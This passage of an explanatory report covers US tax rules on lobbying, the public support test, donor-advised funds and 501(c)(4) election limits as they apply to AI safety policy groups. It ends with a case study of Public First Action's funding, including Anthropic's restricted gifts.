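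Large charities can also decline the election and rely on the vague test. Florida Nonprofit Alliance's *501(h) Election* says this may be better for organizations with large direct lobbying budgets. A charity with a $100 million budget that spends $4 million on lobbying exceeds the cap fourfold, but it spends only 4 percent of its budget, which is below the figure in the 1955 case. This approach is risky because later courts have refused to treat a percentage as decisive, and the penalty is loss of the exemption.

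### How many charities use the election

Faulk, Kim and MacIndoe (2023), in *The Retreat of Influence*, counted the charities that had made the election and reported lobbying. The number rose from 848 in the early 1990s to 2,993 around 2003, and then to 5,200 in returns filed between 2016 and 2019. The latest figure is still little more than 1 percent of the public charities that file full tax returns. Most charities don't lobby, so it is more useful to look at the share of lobbying charities that had made the election, which rose from a third to just over half.

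The Joint Committee on Taxation gives a lower share. In 2018, 3,448 charities that had made the election reported lobbying, compared with 6,070 that had not. Those that had not made it spent $462 million on lobbying, about two-thirds of the total. Faulk and her colleagues left out hospitals and universities, and in their figures the two groups spent similar amounts. Large institutions that would find the cap too low therefore probably account for part of the difference, although the two counts also cover different years.

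Many charities do not know that they are allowed to lobby. In a 2022 survey of 2,282 charities, Faulk and colleagues found that only 32 percent knew they could support or oppose federal legislation. In a similar survey in 2000, the figure was 54 percent among charities that had not made the 501(h) election. The earlier survey deliberately included more charities that lobbied, so the real drop may be smaller. Larger charities knew more, but only half of those with budgets of $10 million or more knew they could formally lobby. AI policy groups are probably better informed, because they often employ former government staff.

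Some charities may also fear punishment. In The Conversation's *Charities are allowed to do some lobbying*, several nonprofit scholars write that the IRS very rarely fines a charity or revokes its exemption for lobbying too much, but that when it does, other charities become more cautious.

### Why foundations forbid lobbying that the law allows

Many foundations restrict their grants to public charities more than federal tax law requires. Their grant agreements forbid the charity to use any of the money for lobbying, and this clause binds the charity by contract. The law requires such a clause only for grants to organizations that are not public charities, such as 501(c)(4) organizations. Adler & Colvin suggest that a foundation can often just state that it has not earmarked the grant for lobbying, which leaves the charity free to lobby with the money.

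The most common explanation is that foundations misunderstand the law. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *IRS Reaffirms Grants to Charities That Lobby* quotes an advocacy group, Charity Lobbying in the Public Interest, which blamed foundation executives and "many of their professional advisers" for assuming that such grants were illegal. Habit is probably another reason. Grantmakers In Health, an association of health funders, advised foundations to read every clause of their standard agreement instead of only updating the dates. A foundation that uses one template for all its grants may be holding public charities to a clause it needs only for other recipients.

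A foundation can also have good reasons for the restriction. It may want its money to pay for research, or it may not want opponents of a bill to associate it with the campaign for it. The Foundation Advocacy Initiative's *The Downside of Private Foundations Using Restrictive Grant Agreements* accepts that a restriction can be worthwhile if it benefits the foundation more than it harms the charity. Much of the evidence that these clauses are common comes from groups that want charities to lobby more, and these groups refer to "many" foundations without counting them, so it is hard to say how much lobbying the clauses prevent, in AI policy or elsewhere.

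Foundation money does reach charities that work on policy. Faulk and colleagues found that charities engaged in lobbying or other advocacy got 17 percent of their revenue from foundations and companies, compared with 14 percent for other charities. They got a smaller share from individuals, 22 percent compared with 34 percent. These figures are evidence against the idea that charities can pay for advocacy only with individuals' money. They don't show that foundation grants cause advocacy, since larger charities advocate more and may also find it easier to win grants.

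The wording of grants can still make a charity depend on individual donors. Suppose the $4 million AI policy charity gets all its money from foundations, and every grant agreement forbids lobbying. The law allows it to spend up to $350,000 on lobbying, but it has no money it can use for that. Individual donors could supply the $350,000, or one foundation could remove the lobbying ban from a $350,000 general support grant.

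## The public support test and reliance on one funder

A charity may lobby within these limits only while it remains a public charity. Most AI policy groups keep that status by passing the public support test. A group that gets most of its budget from Good Ventures can find the test hard to pass. Advisers who say that AI safety charities need individual donors alongside a large funder are usually thinking of this rule, and the arithmetic partly supports their advice.

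### How the calculation works

Charities funded mainly by gifts and grants usually rely on the test in section 170(b)(1)(A)(vi) of the tax code. A charity passes if public support makes up at least one-third of its total support over five years, counting the year being tested and the four before it. A charity that passes for one year also keeps its public charity status for the next.

Total support, the denominator, includes gifts, grants, membership fees and investment income. The regulation the IRS applies excludes the value of volunteers' time and whatever a charity earns from its own charitable work, such as fees for a training course. Government money can count as either support or earnings. A grant to publish AI safety research for everyone to use would count as support. A payment for testing models that an agency wants to buy would probably count as earnings, because the testing meets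 the agency's own needs. In one of the regulation's examples, an organization can't pass the test because it receives $500,000 under a contract to improve a vehicle the federal government uses and only $5,000 in gifts.

Public support, the numerator, includes all support from government and all grants from other charities that pass this same test, unless a donor earmarked the money. Gifts from any other donor, including a private foundation, count only up to 2 percent of total support. The cap covers everything the donor gives over the five years, combined with gifts from the donor's spouse, close relatives and the companies they largely own, so Tuna and Moskovitz share one cap. Investment income does not count toward the numerator, so a large endowment makes the test harder to pass.

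The regulation gives the example of a charity with $600,000 of total support, half of it from investments. A city and a local community fund each gave $40,000, which counts in full, as does the $50,000 from donors who gave less than the $12,000 cap. Six larger donors gave a total of $170,000, but only $12,000 from each counts, or $72,000 in all. Public support comes to $202,000, or 33.67 percent, and the charity passes by about $2,000.

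Charities that earn part of their income from fees can use a different test, under section 509(a)(2), which covers the same five years, according to the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*. The section 170 test counts a dominant funder's money up to the cap, but according to the IRS's *Notice 2017-73* (2017), gifts from a substantial contributor do not count at all under section 509(a)(2). A substantial contributor is, roughly, anyone who has given more than $5,000 and more than 2 percent of all the contributions the charity has ever received. An AI policy group with little earned income and one big funder will therefore nearly always prefer the section 170 test.

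### A charity with one dominant funder

Suppose an AI policy charity receives $10 million over five years. One foundation gives $8 million, a second funder gives $500,000, and small donors give the remaining $1.5 million. The cap is 2 percent of $10 million, or $200,000 per donor.

| Source | Gifts over five years | Amount that counts as public support |
|---|---|---|
| Largest funder | $8,000,000 | $200,000 |
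| Second funder | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| Small donors | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Total | $10,000,000 | $1,900,000 |

Public support is 19 percent of the total, well short of one-third. A "small" donor here is anyone who gives up to $200,000 over five years, or $40,000 a year. The charity needs a range of donors but not a mass membership, since eight unrelated donors giving $187,500 each could supply the whole $1.5 million.

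Small donors would have to give about $2.03 million more, which would more than double their giving. This exceeds the $1.43 million shortfall because new gifts also increase the total support used in the one-third calculation. If small donors give another x million dollars, total support in millions becomes 10 + x, and each of the two large funders counts for 2 percent of that. Public support is then 1.5 + x + 0.04(10 + x), which equals one-third of 10 + x when x is about 2.03.

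The charity could also pass by cutting its largest funder's contribution from $8 million to about $3.1 million, which would halve its budget. Few charities would choose this. It is also an odd result for a rule about public support, since the public would be giving the same amount as before.

More generally, if a charity has n donors above the cap and no money from government or other public charities, its public support is s + 0.02n, where s is the share of total support that comes from small donors. Small donors must therefore supply at least 1/3 − 0.02n of total support. The table applies this rule and also shows the share needed to reach 10 percent, the minimum for an alternative test.

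| Donors above the cap | Small donors' share needed for one-third | Small donors' share needed for 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 8% |
| 2 | 29.3% | 6% |
| 5 | 23.3% | None |
| 10 | 13.3% | None |
| 17 | None | None |

Suppose a charity's only income is small gifts and money from one large funder. To meet the one-third threshold, small donors must give at least 31.3 percent of total support, and the funder can give up to 68.7 percent. Each dollar of small gifts allows about $2.19 from the funder. At the 10 percent minimum, the shares are 8 and 92 percent, and each dollar allows $11.50. A charity with no small gifts can still meet the one-third threshold if seventeen unrelated donors each give more than 2 percent.

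A fundraiser could fairly tell a donor that a $1,000 gift lets the charity accept another $2,190 from its main funder, but only if the charity is right at the one-third line. A charity with 45 percent public support gains no such benefit from the gift. The rule also doesn't require the funder to give the $2,190. Donors can check a charity's public support calculation on Schedule A of its annual tax return, which is public.

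### The 10 percent alternative

A charity whose public support is below one-third of its total support can still qualify under the facts-and-circumstances test. Public support must be at least 10 percent of the total, and the charity must either run a genuine, continuing effort to raise money from the public or do work designed to attract support from government and other public charities. The IRS lets a young charity limit its fundraising to the people most likely to provide seed money.

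If the charity meets both conditions, the IRS then weighs several other facts:

- how far public support exceeds 10 percent;
- whether the money comes from a representative range of people or from one family;
- whether the board represents the public or the main donors;
- whether the public uses the charity's services, facilities or research;
- for a membership group, whether its dues and activities are open to a broad range of people.

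A charity need not satisfy all of these factors, and several suit AI safety groups rather well. The IRS considers whether a charity works in a special field that would appeal to a limited number of people when it decides what counts as a representative range of donors. Experts in the charity's field count toward a representative board, so academic researchers could help meet that factor. A research institution also gets credit for regularly publishing scholarly studies that universities or the public widely use.

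Examples in the regulation show how this works. An orchestra gets $200,000 from each of two unrelated donors and $120,000 from a community fund, so its public support is 27 percent. It passes, partly because its board consists of a professor, a banker, a doctor and two other local figures. An art museum founded by one family has 25 percent public support and also passes. Family members hold less than a fifth of its board seats, and it raises its public money in gifts of under $100. A public garden gets 95 percent of its support from an endowment given by one person and 5 percent from members. Because its public support is below 10 percent, it fails regardless of who is on its board or how many people visit.

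The remaining example is the closest to the AI policy charity. A man sets up a grantmaking trust with himself and two relatives as the only trustees, and its only fundraising is an annual ball at his house, where couples give $100. The trust has 17 percent public support. The AI policy charity's public support is only two points higher, but the trust fails mainly because it barely seeks outside money and the founder's family controls it.

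An AI policy charity with 19 percent public support would have a good case if it had an independent board, published research that others used, and asked many people for money. It would have a poor one if the large funder's staff filled the board and nobody had tried to raise money elsewhere. The test allows heavy dependence on one funder, but because it relies on judgment rather than a calculation, a charity that uses it year after year can't be certain what the IRS would conclude in an audit.

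### What happens to a charity that fails

A new charity keeps public status for its first five tax years, without having to meet either percentage, if the IRS could reasonably expect when it applies that it will attract broad support. For its sixth year, it can qualify using its figures for either its first five years or its second through sixth. A group that began in January 2022 has therefore not had to meet either percentage as of December 2026. For 2027, it can use its figures for 2022 to 2026 or for 2023 to 2027.

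An established charity keeps its public charity status for the first year it fails the public support test. Suppose it passes for 2025, then fails both the one-third test and the 10 percent alternative for 2026 and 2027. It is still a public charity in 2026, because passing for 2025 also qualifies it for the following year. It becomes a private foundation on January 1, 2027. That year, it files a foundation's tax return, pays the tax on investment income, and may owe a tax if it ends its foundation status. All the other foundation rules apply from 2028.

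For a policy group, the lobbying ban would do the most harm. The 1.39 percent investment tax matters little to a group that spends its grants as they arrive. Fundraising would also become harder, because other foundations would have to exercise expenditure responsibility over their grants to the group, and the ceiling on its donors' deductions could fall from 60 percent of income to 30 percent. A group that runs its own programs may avoid the lower ceiling by qualifying as a private operating foundation, but it still could not lobby.

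Foundation lawyers call a grant "tipping" if it is large enough to push a public charity into private foundation status. This worries funders because they could find that they have made a grant to a private foundation without the checks the law requires. But the regulation lets a funder rely on the charity's IRS letter until the IRS announces a change of status, unless the funder was responsible for the change, knew of the act that caused it, or had learned that the IRS had told the charity it would lose its classification.

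The funder can show that it was not responsible for the charity's loss of status by getting a written statement from the charity that the grant will not cause it to lose that status. An officer must sign the statement, which must summarize the last five years' finances in enough detail to satisfy a reasonably prudent person. This protection does not cover the charity's founders or managers, but the charity can ask the IRS for a ruling before it accepts their money.

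An outside funder that gets such a statement therefore has little legal reason to limit its grants to a third or half of a charity's budget. It may have other reasons, such as wanting the charity to survive if the grants stop. But if a large funder asks a charity to find other donors because of the public support test, the charity should check its own percentage before assuming the law requires them.

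Some organizations do not have to meet the public support test. A research center inside a university shares the university's status, which does not depend on who gives the money. The test also does not apply to 501(c)(4) organizations, so one donor can pay all the costs of a 501(c)(4) advocacy group indefinitely.

### Which other money helps

A large gift from a second very rich donor can lower a charity's public support percentage. Suppose a new donor gives $2.03 million to the charity with $10 million. The same amount in small gifts would have brought public support to one-third. The cap rises slightly with the total, but only about $241,000 of the new gift counts. Public support is now about $2.22 million out of $12.03 million, or 18.5 percent, slightly lower than before. A gift of $204,000 from the same donor would have raised it to 20.7 percent. A gift close to the cap therefore helps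 more with the test, though a larger one adds more to the budget.

The cap applies to each donor, regardless of who recommended the grant. If several of the smaller donors that Coefficient Giving advises were unrelated to one another and gave directly to the charity, each would have a separate cap, even if the same Coefficient staff recommended every grant.

Grants from publicly supported charities count in full as public support. A $2.03 million grant from such a charity would count as much as the same sum from small donors. The exception is money that a donor has "expressly or impliedly earmarked" for the recipient. If a donor gives $1 million to a community foundation on the understanding that it will pass the money to an AI policy group, the group must treat the $1 million as that donor's gift.

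Grants from donor-advised funds also count in full. The organizations that run these funds usually pass the public support test themselves, because so many people open accounts with them. According to the IRS notice, charities would therefore ordinarily count the grants as public support "without limitation". If the largest funder in the example recommended its $8 million through a donor-advised fund, the charity's public support would rise from 19 percent to 97 percent. Moving only $1.43 million of the $8 million would bring it to one-third, without any new supporters.

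This is hard to reconcile with the rule on implied earmarking, because the donor names the charity that will receive the grant. The usual justification is that the organization running the fund owns the money and may refuse the recommendation.

### The proposal to look through donor-advised funds

In 2017, the Treasury and the IRS described this practice as a potential abuse and said they were considering a change. For the public support test only, a charity would treat a grant from a donor-advised fund as a gift from the person who put the money into the fund. All anonymous gifts, including grants from funds whose donors the charity could not identify, would count as coming from one person. A charity could count a grant in full only if the organization making it stated that the money did not come from a donor-advised fund, or that no donor had advised on it.

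The change would have returned the example charity's public support to 19 percent. It could also have hurt charities with many donors. Suppose $1 million of the charity's $1.5 million in small gifts came from dozens of people who gave anonymously through donor-advised funds. Their gifts would have shared a single cap of $200,000, and public support would have fallen to 11 percent, barely enough for the 10 percent alternative.

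The Institute for Free Speech, an advocacy group, urged the IRS in February 2020 to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the change would be unconstitutional and inconsistent with existing law, according to *Case Made for Jettisoning Proposal to Change Public Support Regulation* (2020) in Bruce R. Hopkins' Nonprofit Counsel.

The Treasury has not adopted the change. It proposed detailed regulations on donor-advised funds in November 2023, but *Hot Off the Presses*, a legal commentary on them, reports that they would not change the public support rule. The regulations were still not final in May 2026, according to the Council on Foundations' *Taxes on Taxable Distributions from Donor Advised Funds under Section 4966*.

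The Treasury kept the public support question on its yearly list of planned guidance for some time, including in 2024–2025. ArentFox Schiff's *IRS and Treasury Release 2025-2026 Guidance Plan* includes it among the items omitted from the next list. According to KPMG (2025), the official explanation was that some projects fell outside the government's priorities for the year. That is a decision about staff time, and the Treasury may still think the change is a good idea.

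The newest list, from September 29, 2026, includes guidance on "certain donor advised fund arrangements", but under the sections of the code on improper grants and reporting. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Treasury and IRS 2026-2027 Priority Guidance Plan* (2026) does not include the public support calculation among the projects it highlights for tax-exempt organizations. For now, charities can continue to count donor advised fund grants in full. A charity that needs these grants to pass the test should still know what its percentage would be without them, since a later administration could revive the proposal.

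### Unusual grants

Because of the five-year window, one large gift can cause a charity problems for years. For example, a charity might raise $400,000 a year, all from small donors, and then receive $8 million from a new donor in 2026. Its five-year total becomes $10 million, of which $2.2 million, or 22 percent, counts as public support. The figure stays at 22 percent through 2030 because every five-year window until then includes the gift.

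The IRS lets a charity exclude such a gift from both the numerator and the denominator if it qualifies as an unusual grant. Excluding the $8 million would return this charity to 100 percent public support. The donor should be a disinterested party who was attracted by the charity's public support, and the gift must be unusual or unexpected in size and large enough to threaten the charity's status as a public charity. The charity can ask the IRS for a ruling before the gift arrives, but the IRS may decline to give one.

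The IRS approved one such request in a letter released on June 5, 2026. Ezel's *Large one-time foundation grant treated as an excludable "unusual grant"* (2026) reproduces the letter, with the names and the amount removed. The charity, which supports social enterprises, had lost its federal funding. In response, a foundation that had previously given it modest sums offered a large one-time grant. In agreeing to exclude the grant, the IRS noted that the foundation had not created the charity or held authority over it, that the charity was still raising money from others, and that it had passed the test in earlier years without excluding anything. The charity uses the section 509(a)(2) test, but the IRS also relied on the regulation for the section 170 test. Other charities cannot cite the letter as precedent.

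A charity that gets most of its budget from the same foundation every year is in a very different position. The IRS looks less favorably on a gift from a donor who has already supplied a substantial part of the charity's support. It also treats repeated use of unusual grants for ordinary running costs as a sign that the charity may not attract public support in future. An AI safety group could probably not exclude its fourth annual grant from Good Ventures. It would have a much better chance of excluding a single large gift from someone who had never supported it before, especially if the gift were cash or easily sold shares, and a better chance still if the gift were a bequest.

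### The OpenAI Foundation

Under the test, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT, is legally a public charity even though almost all of its wealth comes from one company. According to a New York Times report on its latest tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the foundation began 2025 with about $14 million. After OpenAI restructured that October, the foundation held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion, more than the Gates Foundation or any other private foundation in the country.

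Some commentators thought that the restructuring had turned the OpenAI Foundation into a private foundation. The legal scholar Aprill, in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, concludes that it still qualifies as a public charity. This is probably partly because the test measures what a charity receives and ignores most of what it owns. If a charity's unsold shares rise in value, the increase does not count as support, and the tax code also excludes gains from selling them. A charity can therefore become very rich without adding much to its total support, which is the denominator in the test.

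The classification affects both how much the OpenAI Foundation must give away and how much of OpenAI it can own. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* notes that the foundation is exempt from the rule that private foundations must pay out 5 percent a year. Five percent of $167 billion is about $8.4 billion, roughly 200 times the $41 million that it gave away in 2025. The comparison is a little unfair because the foundation had held its new stake for only about two months by the end of that year, but the gap would still be very wide if it gave ten times as much. Private foundations also generally cannot hold more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock, and the OpenAI Foundation's stake was about 26 percent. As a private foundation, it would probably have to sell some of its shares over time.

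The OpenAI Foundation's status also affects the AI safety groups it funds. If it qualifies under the section 170 test, its grants count in full as public support for the charities that receive them, while grants from Good Ventures count only up to the cap. If the AI policy charity in the example had received its $8 million from the OpenAI Foundation, it would report 97 percent public support and pass easily. It would still depend for four-fifths of its money on one funder, whose wealth consists almost entirely of a stake in an AI developer that the charity may want to see regulated.

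## Advocacy through 501(c)(4) organizations

An AI policy group that depends on one donor can avoid the public support test by organizing as a 501(c)(4) organization instead of a charity. It is also exempt from the limits on charities' lobbying. But its donors cannot take the charitable deduction, and foundations can fund it only under strict conditions.

### What a 501(c)(4) organization may do

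The tax code exempts groups that operate "exclusively for the promotion of social welfare", which means the good of the community rather than of members or owners. The IRS allows lobbying to be such a group's main activity, as long as the legislation relates to the group's purpose. Unlike a private foundation, it does not need to keep its studies balanced or wait for a committee's written invitation to testify.

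A 501(c)(4) organization may also do election work that no charity may do, such as endorsing candidates and running partisan get-out-the-vote drives, according to the law firm Steptoe. It can also give money to a super PAC. Under section 527(f) of the tax code, the organization may owe tax at the 21 percent corporate rate on the smaller of its election spending and its investment income. A group that spent $2 million on election ads and earned $50,000 in interest would owe about $10,500.

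A charity that loses its exemption because it lobbied too much may not become a 501(c)(4) organization afterwards. A charity that expects to lobby heavily therefore has to set up a separate organization beforehand.

### How much election work is too much

Election work must not be a 501(c)(4) organization's primary activity, but nobody has settled what "primary" means. In *Freedom Path, Inc. v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia traced the confusion to a 1959 Treasury regulation, under which a group operates "exclusively" for social welfare if it is "primarily engaged" in promoting it. Campaigning for or against candidates does not count as promoting social welfare under the same regulation. The IRS reconciled these provisions in 1967 and 1981 rulings by letting a group do some campaigning if social welfare remained its primary activity.

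Most people take this to mean that election work must stay below half of the group's spending. In 2015 the IRS commissioner, John Koskinen, put the line at 49 percent. Steptoe reports that others suggest 30 or 40 percent, and a legal commentary on Mondaq also reads past IRS practice as supporting 40 percent. In the Freedom Path case, the IRS itself argued for a stricter standard, under which election work could not be more than an "insubstantial" part of what the group does. For a group that spends $10 million a year, the readings give very different answers:

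| Reading of "primary" | Election spending allowed |
|---|---|
| Less than half | Just under $5 million |
| 40 percent | $4 million |
| 30 percent | $3 million |
| No more than an insubstantial part | No fixed figure, but "significantly less than" 49 percent |

Even a group that spends less than 50 percent of its money on elections could fail to qualify as a 501(c)(4) under the first reading. The court noted that if a group has more than two distinct purposes, its primary one might be the largest. A group that spent 40 percent on elections, 30 percent on lobbying and 30 percent on research could then fail to qualify, unless the IRS counted the lobbying and research together as social welfare.

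Freedom Path, a conservative advocacy group, applied for 501(c)(4) status in 2011, and the IRS refused it in 2020. Current Federal Tax Developments' *District Court Finds IRS Standards for § 501(c)(4) Status Unconstitutionally Vague* (2025) reports that an IRS appeals officer classified 52 percent of the group's spending as political. That figure depended on which ads the officer counted as political. An ad that asks people to vote for a candidate always counts as political. For ads about policy, the IRS weighs eleven factors from a 2004 ruling. An ad looks more political if it names a candidate, targets voters in a particular election or runs during the campaign, and less political if it names a bill or coincides with a vote in the legislature.

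These factors can be hard to apply, and IRS officials could reasonably disagree about whether one AI safety ad was election work. In early 2026 the 501(c)(4) organization Public First Action ran a campaign with the line "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer". The ad named and praised a member of Congress in an election year, which suggests election work. But it asked viewers to call Gottheimer and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards", not to vote for him, and a 501(c)(4) may spend without limit on asking people to call their representatives about AI policy.

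Judge Jia Cobb held in September 2025 that the IRS's standards were unconstitutionally vague as applied to Freedom Path. The group could not know how much election work was too much, or how officials would weigh the factors that decide what counts as such work. The IRS cannot easily fix this because Congress's spending laws have barred it from issuing new guidance on the question since the 2016 budget. Cobb therefore asked both sides to propose a workable standard. At a hearing in May 2026, according to Law360's *FREEDOM PATH, INC v. INTERNAL REVENUE SERVICE et al*, government lawyers urged the court not to set a bright-line test. Ethics groups had already told the court that both sides' proposals were too lax.

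The decision covers only Freedom Path, so other groups still face the old standard. Wagenmaker Law's *Freedom Path's Section 501(c)(4) Journey Continues* advises them not to rely on the 49 percent figure. In a separate case in 2024, a federal appeals court denied 501(c)(4) status to a health care organization because it had a substantial purpose other than social welfare, without asking whether that purpose was primary. That case did not involve elections, but a court that applied the same test to campaign spending could deny status to a group that spends well under 50 percent of its money on campaigns.

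A vague rule also leaves room for selective enforcement. In 2013 a Treasury inspector general found that IRS staff had singled out applicants by their names or policy positions, as Leddy recalls in *Cloudy Future for 501(c)(4) Orgs*. Two lawyers quoted there expect more groups to apply for a formal IRS letter confirming their status, though the law does not require one. A group can rely on the letter as long as its activities don't change materially.

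### Who can fund one

A private foundation may give to a 501(c)(4) organization, but only for charitable work such as research or public education. It can't make the kind of general support grant that lets a charity decide to spend the money on lobbying. It must also exercise expenditure responsibility. Adler (1997), in *Proactive Grantmaking Can Reach Beyond the Public Charity Grantee*, sets out four steps, which still apply:

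1. Before making the grant, the foundation looks into the group's history, managers and experience, and keeps a written record of what it finds.
2. The two sign an agreement that states the purpose of the grant. The group promises to repay money it does not use for that purpose, keep records the foundation can inspect, and spend nothing from the grant on lobbying or elections.
3. The group reports each year on how it spent the money and what progress it made.
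4. The foundation describes the grant on its own public tax return, including whether the group diverted any of the money.

A foundation that learns of misuse has to act on it, or the grant becomes a taxable expenditure. Poor records can also make a grant a taxable expenditure. In a 1989 case, the Tax Court found that a charitable trust had made one because it had not documented its supervision of a grant as the law requires, even though it had supervised the grant. On a $500,000 grant, that mistake would now cost $100,000 in tax. Adler writes that many foundations, especially those without professional staff, hesitate to make such grants because of the paperwork, although many already monitor their project grants in much the same way.

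A restricted grant can still help a group lobby. Suppose a 501(c)(4) organization planned to spend $300,000 of its own money on a study of AI risks. If a foundation pays for the study, the group can spend its own $300,000 on lobbying instead. This helps only a group that already has unrestricted money from someone else.

Donor-advised funds face a similar rule. The charity that runs the fund owes a 20 percent tax on a grant to a 501(c)(4) organization unless the grant has a charitable purpose and the charity exercises expenditure responsibility. Many of these charities handle thousands of small grants and refuse to make grants to 501(c)(4) organizations because they would have to monitor each such grant separately. A donor who has put $1 million into a donor-advised fund may therefore be unable to send any of it to a 501(c)(4) organization, even for research.

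Companies and individuals may give as much as they like to a 501(c)(4) organization, which may spend the money on lobbying or, within its overall limit, on elections. Some states restrict foreign money. Steptoe reports that Connecticut bars a 501(c)(4) organization from spending on candidate elections or ballot measures if at least 20 percent of its income comes from foreign owners. Florida forbids registered tax-exempt groups to accept anything of value from people or entities from seven countries, including China and Russia. AI safety groups with international donors need to check these rules.

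### Charities with a 501(c)(4) arm

Many advocacy groups run both a charity and an affiliated 501(c)(4) organization. The charity takes deductible gifts and foundation grants and does research, while the 501(c)(4) does most of the lobbying and any election work. The affiliate's lobbying does not count toward the charity's limit, so a charity with a $4 million budget may spend up to $350,000 on lobbying, and its affiliate may add whatever it can raise separately. When the Supreme Court upheld the lobbying limits on charities in 1983, three justices wrote that the limits were constitutional because a charity could lobby through a 501(c)(4) affiliate.

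A charity and its 501(c)(4) arm must be separate legal entities with separate accounts, but they can share offices and employees. Steptoe advises them to write a cost-sharing agreement and keep it up to date, so that each pays for what it uses. Suppose a policy director earns $200,000 and spends 60 percent of the year on the charity's research and 40 percent lobbying for the arm. The charity should pay $120,000 of the salary and the arm $80,000, and they should split the director's benefits and office space in the same proportion. Time sheets are the usual evidence of how shared employees divide their time.

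If the arm paid only $30,000, the charity would have spent $50,000 on lobbying, which would count toward its limit. If the director had been working on an election instead, the charity would have broken a ban that applies to any amount. Only the arm can safely pay more than its share. The charity may make grants to the arm, but it should restrict them to charitable work, because an unrestricted grant counts toward the charity's lobbying limit, up to the amount the arm spends on lobbying.

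### The main AI safety groups

Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies in Washington and has both a charity and a 501(c)(4) organization. Coefficient Giving has made large grants for the work of both. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the research charity Center for AI Safety, co-sponsored SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The AI Policy Network and the Secure AI Project also press for AI laws. The Future of Life Institute, which received a very large gift from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, also has a 501(c)(4) arm.

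Several of these groups were looking for money in 2025, although the AI Policy Network appears to have since raised enough for most of 2026. The Secure AI Project particularly wanted individual donors, however small their gifts, to show that it had broad support. The reason is probably political, since a legislator may take a group more seriously if it has many supporters. No tax rule requires a 501(c)(4) organization to show broad support.

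Tax returns show little about who funds these organizations. Form 990, the public return, gives a group's total revenue, and one of its schedules covers political activity. But a 501(c)(4) organization doesn't have to give its donors' names even to the IRS, as Chung (2023), of the Congressional Research Service, told Congress. The public usually learns of a donor only when the donor chooses to disclose the gift or a foundation has to list the grant on its own return. The returns also arrive late. A group that uses the calendar year doesn't have to file for 2026 until May 2027, six months after the midterm elections, and it can get an extension to November.

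### Public First Action

The best documented case is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) organization that campaigns for stronger AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead it. It has three related super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democratic candidates, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and Public First for both.

On February 12, 2026, the AI developer Anthropic (2026) announced that it was giving Public First Action $20 million. The company said the group would educate the public and support policies such as transparency rules for AI companies and export controls on AI chips. The announcement did not mention any restrictions on the money. Many journalists assumed it would pay for campaign ads, and Bloomberg Government's headline that day was *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

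In April, Transformer, a publication about AI and politics, asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. Anthropic replied that it had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* argues that the earlier silence probably helped Public First Action. Politicians and other donors mistakenly thought one of the richest AI companies was paying for its election work, which made the group look like a match for Leading the Future, the super PAC network that favors lighter regulation.

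A week later, filings showed that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* concluded that, given the restriction, this money must have come from donors other than Anthropic, none of whom Public First Action had named.

Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then. In July it announced another $20 million, which should bring the total to at least $100 million. This time the company stated the restriction openly and described it more broadly, saying that the group could not spend either gift on trying to sway candidate elections, whether federal, state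 or local.

By September 30, Public First Action had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, about $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports the same amounts from federal filings. The total is about $24.3 million, more than four times the April figure. If Public First Action kept to Anthropic's terms, all of this money came from donors the group does not have to name.

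Some supporters gave directly to the super PACs, so their names are public. Individuals had given about $3.9 million to Public First by the end of September. Anthropic employees gave roughly four-fifths of that, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei, though the company's own money stayed out of the elections. Even with these gifts, unnamed donors to Public First Action supplied more than four-fifths of the outside money that reached the three super PACs.

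Anthropic's restricted gifts may also have made room for more election spending. Election work has to stay below some share of the group's total activity, so each dollar Anthropic adds to public education allows other donors to put more into campaigns. If the limit is half, giving $24.3 million to super PACs requires at least $24.3 million in other spending. A 40 percent limit would require about $36.5 million, and a 30 percent limit about $56.7 million. Anthropic's $40 million, once spent, would be enough by itself to meet the first two requirements.

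### The argument over secret donors

A super PAC must name its donors, but when a 501(c)(4) organization gives to one, the filing usually shows only the organization's name. Transformer called it ironic that Public First Action relied on this arrangement, because the group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. As of April, Public First Action was the only AI-related 501(c)(4) organization sending money to super PACs. Its main opponent, Leading the Future, is itself a super PAC and names its donors, but it also funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) organization that doesn't.

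Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on money in politics, argues in *Demanding Disclosure from Dark Money Nonprofits (Freedom Path v. IRS)* that groups wanting to spend on elections can already use political organizations under section 527 of the tax code, which have to disclose their donors. It sees no legal basis for letting 501(c)(4) organizations do the same work without disclosing theirs. If the court in the Freedom Path case accepted a strict version of this argument, and other courts followed, a group like Public First Action would have to raise most of its election money from disclosed donors.

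Critics of Public First Action also worry that Anthropic might gain from the AI rules the group supports. Anthropic would have to comply with them, but they might hurt its competitors more. Voters can't tell how much of the $24.3 million came from people with a financial stake in Anthropic. Judging by the donors who are public, it could be a large share, although people who give openly may differ from those who don't.

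Public First Action declined to discuss its donors with Transformer. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000 to one of the super PACs under his own name, said that the group's use of a 501(c)(4) organization "seems pretty standard". He is right that the practice is common in Washington, and nothing in the public record suggests that it was illegal. But being common doesn't answer the complaint that voters should know who is paying.

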